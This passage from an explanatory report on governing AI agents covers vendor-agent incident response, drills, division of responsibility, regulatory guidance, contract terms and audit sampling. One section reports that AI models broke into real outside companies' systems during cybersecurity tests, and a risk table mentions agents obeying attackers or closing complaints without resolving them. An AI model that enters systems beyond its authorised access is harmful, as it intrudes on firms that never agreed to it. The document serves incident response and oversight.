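2. Cut access at the manufacturer's own services. Staff should disable the agent's accounts, revoke its access and refresh tokens, and replace its API keys. They should disable accounts instead of deleting them, because deletion may remove evidence. If a complete stop would halt deliveries, they can block payments and exports first.

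3. Copy the logs to a separate system and ask vendors for records that customers can't normally see. Larsen and colleagues advised Drift customers to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attacker had run.

4. Search from the earliest date on which the attacker could have had access, not from the date of vendor B's call. Useful signs include unfamiliar addresses, large exports and recently deleted jobs.

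5. Look for passwords and keys in any data the attacker could have read, and replace them. Cloudflare wrote scanning software for this because its support cases were free text.

6. Follow the task identifiers to other agents. Staff may have to cancel orders, recover credits and remove false information that another agent has stored.

7. Tell affected customers and suppliers what happened and what they should do. Contracts and laws may set deadlines for this.

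8. Reconnect only after vendor B has explained the cause and shown that it has fixed it. The new connection should have fresh credentials, fewer permissions and a list of permitted addresses.

The second and third steps should run at the same time if there are enough people. Waiting for a complete picture before cutting access would give the attacker more time, while a mistaken shutdown usually loses a few hours of work. A company shouldn't wait for a call before starting the first step. It can start when the news reports a breach at one of its vendors, as Elastic did.

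Responding to an incident at one vendor can mean withdrawing access from others too. Cloudflare disconnected every outside product from Salesforce, not only Drift, and reconnected them one at a time with new credentials, which it began replacing every week. Disconnecting them all was cautious, but each product stopped working until it was reconnected.

### What to test in a drill

Staff can check whether a written procedure will stop an agent by pretending that its vendor has reported a compromise and running the steps on a test copy of the agent.

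| Test | How to run it | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the connections | Hide a harmless extra API key beforehand and see whether staff find it | An incomplete inventory |
| Stopping access | Before revocation, start a program that sends a harmless request to each service every minute with the agent's credentials | Services that accept tokens long after revocation |
| Stopping the chain | Let the agent pass a task to a supplier's test system just before revocation | Fresh tokens issued with no cap |
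| Tracing | Plant one faulty test order and ask staff to find where it went wrong | Missing identifiers, or clocks that disagree |
| Protecting evidence | Try to delete a log entry with the agent's account | Logs that an attacker could erase |
| Reaching people | Call the vendor's emergency contact and the agent's owner outside office hours | Wrong numbers and absent owners |
| Working without the agent | Have staff handle its tasks by hand for a morning | Work that nobody remembers how to do |

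The most important result is the time between the decision to cut access and the agent's last successful request. The vendor's console may show the agent as disabled within seconds while a data service keeps accepting its token for 55 minutes. If the manufacturer finds that delay too long, it can shorten token lifetimes for that service or have the service check each token with the issuer.

At least one drill should also include somebody from supplier D. The manufacturer's staff can't revoke the carrier's tokens, so during a real incident they would have to ask supplier D to do it.

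### When the intruder is an AI company's test agent

Unlike Drift's customers, who had a contract with Salesloft and knew its agent's name, several firms in 2026 had to deal with agents they had never authorised. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

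The strongest public evidence of whose agents these were came from the developers themselves. A firm's own logs might show what the intruder did and the internet address it used, but an address often leads only to a cloud company that rents out computers. In the Drift investigation, Cloudflare traced the attacker's requests to addresses at two such companies, Amazon and DigitalOcean, but had no name for the attacker except its own label, "GRUB1". Google's investigators call the same attacker "UNC6395".

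A developer can search its records of test runs for the evidence an affected firm lacks. The firm could send likely developers the address the intrusion came from, the exact time and the commands used, and ask them to look for a match. This would be much easier if developers published the addresses they use for tests and attached an identifier to every outgoing request. Software outside the agent's control would have to attach the identifier, because a model that is acting as if it were in a simulation can't be relied on to do so. A firm that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't ask about it, so developers also need to search their records without being asked and contact any affected firms they find.

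Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's AI safety playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The token guidance, at least, gives only indirect help to a firm that an AI company's test agent breaks into. It can make the firm's own tokens harder to steal and misuse, and its advice on logging can help the firm reconstruct what an intruder did. But it divides responsibility between a cloud provider and its customers, and the firm is neither the AI company's cloud provider nor its customer. NIST's proposed project on agent identity doesn't fill this gap either, because it leaves external agents for later.

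For now, such a firm has to treat the agent like any other intruder. It should cut off access, save the logs and replace any credentials the agent could have read, even if the developer says the intrusion was an accident. The developer can then help by handing over the full record of the test and confirming in writing what data it copied and whether it has deleted them.

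## Dividing responsibility between organisations, and auditing it

Suppose supplier D's agent orders 40 pallets for the fictional manufacturer at the agreed price of €12 each, then sends a correction that raises the price to €120. The finance agent matches the €4,800 invoice to the corrected order and prepares the payment. A clerk releases it because the documents agree, and the manufacturer pays €4,320 too much.

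Getting the money back may be fairly simple. The supply contract fixes the price, so supplier D probably owes a refund whatever happened inside its software. Preventing another wrong payment is harder, because the manufacturer has to find out which fault caused this one, and much of the evidence belongs to other companies.

| Possible cause | Who could have prevented it | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
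| Supplier D's agent misread a price list | Supplier D | Supplier D's logs |
| An attacker took over supplier D's agent | Supplier D | Supplier D's logs, and perhaps the manufacturer's sign-in records |
| The finance agent used to query large price changes, but stopped when its model changed | The manufacturer, by checking prices in its accounts system, or the model developer, by announcing the change | Cloud C's logs and the developer's version history |
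| The approval screen left out the agreed price | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's own records |

Several of these could be true at once. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which several agents share the work of approving a payment and the result is wrong. Nobody can establish which part failed, because each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented.

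### Who controls what

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates the companies that develop models, provide platforms, build agents, supply tools and deploy the result. One company can have several of these roles. The manufacturer both built and deployed its finance agent, but it only deploys the customer-records agent, which vendor B built. In the case of the wrong payment, control is divided like this:

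| Organisation | What it controls | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves, and when a version changes or ends | Knowledge of the manufacturer's prices and limits |
| Platform vendor (cloud C) | The service on which the agent runs, its logs and its built-in checks | Knowledge of which payments are correct |
| Deploying organisation (the manufacturer) | The agent's instructions, tools, permissions and approvals | A view inside the model or other companies' agents |
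| Supplier (supplier D) | Its own agent, that agent's messages and its choice of subcontractors | Knowledge of how the manufacturer uses the messages |

A company can carry out a duty only if it learns about the problem and can act on it. The clerk is formally responsible for releasing payments, but can't notice a wrong price if the screen shows only the corrected order. The finance agent's owner may have promised to retest the agent after every model change, but can't do so if the developer doesn't announce those changes. A contract could make vendor B pay for every wrong credit its agent requests, but vendor B doesn't set the credit limits.

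For price changes, the manufacturer should therefore be responsible for comparing each invoice with the contract, because it has the contract and the accounts system. Supplier D should be responsible for explaining what its agent sent and for keeping the logs that record it.

### The six agencies' guidance

In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It is advice for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, and it creates no legal duties. The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

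| Group | What it covers | How it could arise at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Agents with more access than they need, and stolen identities | The finance agent can change bank details, although its work never requires it |
| Design and configuration | Unsafe settings, such as checking permissions only when an agent starts | An agent keeps using a permission after staff have withdrawn it |
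| Behaviour | Agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways or obey an attacker | The customer-records agent closes complaints without resolving them |
| Structural | Failures that spread between connected agents and tools | A wrong price passes from supplier D's agent to the finance agent |
| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace or explain | Three companies' logs each explain part of a payment |

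The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a registry of trusted agents and another of third-party components, the latter with an approved list of tools and their versions. Staff should check that each component is up to date and comes from a trusted source, since attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble those of real ones. This advice is mainly for developers and vendors, but the guidance suggests that operators use it when choosing products. The manufacturer can follow the advice fully for the finance agent, but can only ask vendor B whether it does the same for the customer-records agent.

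The most disputed recommendation is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Many already go well beyond this. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents used in recruitment, clinical decision support and the management of critical infrastructure. Terminal 3, one of the companies in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. On a strict reading, the manufacturer would have to withdraw at least three of its four original agents, because they handle bank details, customer records or employees' mail.

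The agencies have good reasons for caution. Prompt injection has no complete fix, and in Hossain and colleagues' experiment people approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests even with the best screen. The agencies also say that current methods of testing agents can miss critical security problems. A company that can't trace or quickly stop its agents has little protection if one fails at a sensitive task.

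However, the guidance sets no threshold for "low-risk", and the danger depends on an agent's permissions as well as its task. Terminal 3's payroll agent receives reference codes instead of salaries or bank details. Before each payroll run, the head of human resources sets a maximum for the total transfer, and special hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits. Payroll is sensitive work, but this agent is arguably safer than a "low-risk" office assistant that can email anyone. A strict ban may also lead employees to use agents that nobody has listed. The agencies themselves recommend that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, which would be largely unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work.

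The recommendation is a sensible default for a new agent, and for any company without a reliable inventory and logs. It is less convincing as a permanent limit on an agent if another system already caps the worst action that agent can take.

Companies can also set the level of human oversight for each type of action instead of for a whole agent. Dayos, an automation company described in IMDA's framework, scored each type of IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%. The scoring depends on sound judgements about each type of request. Dayos rates password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset won't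 recover any data the impostor has copied.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore published the first version of its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance, not law. Under it, companies should assess each use, limit what the agent can do and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk, but they need not restrict agents to low-risk tasks.

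IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It divides the work inside a company between senior managers, who decide what agents may be used for, product teams, security staff and users. It also recommends checking whether human approval still works, for example by measuring how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they decide. A clerk who never rejects a payment may be careless, or the agent may rarely make mistakes. Adding a few deliberately incorrect payments as a test would help show which is true.

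Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, issued and tracked by a central system, and logs should show whether it was acting independently or for a particular user. IMDA's framework would let a company link this identity to a user, a department or a supervising agent, but only a link to a user identifies a person who can answer for the agent. The framework also says that agents should generally not be able to transfer their authority. Taken literally, this rule would stop the office assistant from passing a clerk's request to the customer-records agent, so a company that allows such hand-offs has to treat them as exceptions and record them.

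For agents from outside companies, IMDA recommends that customers set out each side's obligations in the contract and ask the vendor to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data. It also advises them to look for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If these are missing, the customer should consider another product, build its own or give the agent less to do.

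By default, the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, allows an agent built into a vendor's software to work only inside that vendor's own products. MSD reasons that vendors test their agents in their own products but may not have tested them in other companies' products. MSD also reviews more independent agents more strictly, and it is adding automatic enforcement of its rules at a gateway before it allows the most independent ones.

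At the manufacturer, MSD's default would have blocked the link that could carry customer records from vendor B's agent to vendor A's assistant and out by email. It would also have blocked useful work, such as arranging sales visits. The default would not have prevented the wrong payment, because supplier D's agent is supposed to place orders in the manufacturer's systems. The published case describes MSD's policy but gives no figures on incidents before and after it.

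### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system or put it on the market under their name, from deployers, which use it. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2025, updated in October 2026). The new dates cover both providers and deployers. Companies must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI (Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

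The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of the deployers' duties. A company that uses a high-risk system will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them
- suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
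- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider
- tell employees before using the system at their workplace

The manufacturer's agents probably fall outside these rules, but according to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that processes invoices becomes high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose. Other laws still apply, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) wherever an agent handles personal data.

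The AI Act does not define "agent", and agents fit its categories badly. A system's class depends largely on its intended purpose, but a general office assistant can do almost anything its user asks. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. Even if adopted, the guidelines would not bind courts. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it is unsettled whether a provider's description can keep an agent out of the high-risk class, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use it.

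Under the amended law, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, the provider's duties also pass to a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the manufacturer's personnel department set up vendor A's office assistant to rank job applicants, for example, the manufacturer might need technical documentation that only vendor A has. Vendor A would normally have to help, but not if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The manufacturer would then have full responsibility without the information it needs. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when such transfers happen.

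Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, authorities would assess connected agents as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. This would prevent companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a hiring decision between three agents. But if the three agents come from three vendors, no vendor has designed the whole system, and the company that connected them may be held responsible for it.

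The logging duty avoids this problem by covering only the logs that the deployer controls, and the provider has a matching duty for the logs it controls. For the customer-records agent, that would leave most of the logging to vendor B, but neither duty gives the manufacturer a general right to see vendor B's logs. Changes in behaviour are another difficulty. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the law's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

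Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has also required financial firms in the EU to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services from outside companies, mark those that support critical or important functions, and give the register to their supervisor on request. This applies to the manufacturer's bank but not to the manufacturer, which is not a financial firm.

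Such a register is a useful start for an inventory of agents, but it lists contracts rather than agents. One contract for office software may cover hundreds of agents, while an agent the bank built itself would appear only through the contracts with its cloud and model suppliers. A customer's agent that sends the bank payment instructions would not appear at all, because the bank buys no service from that customer.

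### Contract terms that fill the gaps

Contracts can require what the manufacturer has no technical means to obtain. The periods below are starting points for negotiation.

| Term | Example | Why technical controls are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of agents and subcontractors | Supplier D lists every agent that uses the manufacturer's systems or data, and every company to which those agents pass work | The manufacturer sees only the requests that reach it |
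| Notice of model changes | Vendor B gives 14 days' notice, or same-day notice in an emergency | A customer can't inspect a rented model |
| Access to logs | Vendor B keeps records for a year and supplies those for a named task within one working day | The logs are on vendor B's systems |
| Deadline for revocation | Supplier D cuts off an agent within 15 minutes of a request, day or night, and has its subcontractors do the same | The manufacturer can't revoke a carrier's tokens |
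| Breach notice | Vendor B warns a named person within 24 hours of suspecting a breach, even if it doesn't yet know which customers it affects | The vendor may be the only one with signs of the breach |
| Audit rights | The manufacturer may inspect controls once a year and after any incident | Logs show what happened, but not how the vendor manages staff access |
| What agents may agree to | A price change sent by an agent has no effect until a person at the manufacturer confirms it | A valid token doesn't settle who bears a loss |

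If supplier D had argued that the finance agent accepted the new price, the manufacturer could have cited the last term in reply. The deadlines do not stop an agent by themselves, so the manufacturer should test them in its incident drills. The manufacturer has no contract with the carriers, so it should also ask supplier D to put the same terms in its contracts with them.

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider and the companies that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Most free open-source components are exempt. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

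### What a small customer can obtain

A company with a few hundred employees is unlikely to change a large vendor's standard contract. Vendor A will probably refuse to let the manufacturer inspect its offices, or to promise that one customer's agents will be cut off within 15 minutes. The manufacturer can more realistically ask for things that vendor A can give to every customer at little extra cost:

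- a list of subcontractors, with an email when it changes
- a recent report by an independent auditor
- an export of the agents' activity logs
- security notices sent to a monitored address
- a setting that keeps an agent on one model version for a limited time

European customers of any size have some stronger rights where a vendor processes personal data for them. Under the GDPR, the vendor needs the customer's permission to use subcontractors. If the permission is general, the vendor has to announce changes so that the customer can object. It also has to report personal-data breaches without undue delay, provide the information that shows it is meeting its obligations, and allow audits. In practice, a small customer may have to start with an independent auditor's report. These rights don't cover a stock list or a model update that has no effect on personal data.

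The manufacturer has more influence over supplier D, because it pays for transport. It could make access to its ordering system conditional on D declaring its agents and meeting the revocation deadline. If a company refuses an important term, the manufacturer can still reduce the permissions of that company's agent. For example, if vendor B won't announce model changes, the manufacturer can require a person to approve every credit B's agent requests.

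### Auditing one agent from owner to logs

An audit tests whether a company's documented controls exist in practice. The auditor can follow one line of evidence for each agent they select.

1. Call the owner named in the inventory. The owner should know that the agent exists, what it is for and how to stop it.

2. Take the agent's actual permissions from the systems it uses, and compare them with the ones the owner approved. A copy of the approval form isn't enough, because someone may have added permissions later.

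3. Choose a recent action at random from the logs of the service that carried it out. Find out who requested it, under what authority and whether it was within the limits.

4. Ask staff to retrieve the matching records from the agent's vendor, and note how long it takes.

5. If a person approved the action, check what that person saw. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. The evidence it recommends includes a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

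6. For an agent from another company, compare its declared model, tools and subcontractors with the latest information from that company.

For the wrong payment, the second step might show nothing wrong, because the finance agent was allowed to prepare the payment. The third step would show that the payment was ten times the contract price, and the fifth would show that the clerk never saw that price.

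The auditor should decide before the audit what counts as a failure. If a vendor won't supply the records for an agent, the auditor should record that the control could not be verified and count it as a failure in the totals. Leaving such agents out would make the results look best where the company has the least information.

### How many agents to check

The manufacturer has so few agents that it can audit them all. A company with hundreds needs to audit a sample, and a computer should pick it at random, because managers tend to offer the agents they know best. The sample should come from the list of agent records rather than a list of copies, because otherwise an office assistant with 600 copies would fill most of it.

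Suppose an auditor checks 60 agents and finds no failures. If a share *p* of all the listed agents were faulty, the chance of missing every one would be about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the listed agents are faulty. On a list of 300 agents, that still allows about 15 faulty ones. A single failure in the 60 would raise the limit to almost 8%. Stricter limits quickly become expensive:

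| Highest share of faulty agents the company wants to rule out | Agents to check, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the list has only 300 agents, the last row would in effect mean checking every one. A better use of time is to check every agent that can move money or read sensitive data, and a random sample of the others. The percentage then applies only to those others.

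The result covers only agents on the list. In the earlier inventory example, a company had listed 300 agents and estimated that 60 more were missing. Even if all 60 were faulty, a sample from the list could contain no faulty agents. The true share of faulty agents could be as high as 75 in 360 (the 60 missing agents plus 15 on the list), or about 21%.

Auditors can look for unlisted agents by choosing random actions from the records of an important service, such as the accounts system, and tracing each one back to a person or a listed agent. If they can't trace an action to either, it may have come from an unlisted agent. This method won't find agents that never use that service, and when an action is traced to an employee, the auditor still has to ask whether the employee or an agent did the work.

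Auditing a sample of agents can also miss rare mistakes. An agent that gets one payment in a thousand wrong will usually pass a check of one action, so companies need to sample actions too. Dayos has a reviewer check a selection of its agent's automatic actions every two weeks. If the finance agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and a random sample of 60 contains no errors, up to about 490 of the others could still be wrong. For payments, automatically comparing every invoice with the contract price is cheaper than checking a larger sample, and it would have stopped the €4,800 payment before the clerk saw it.
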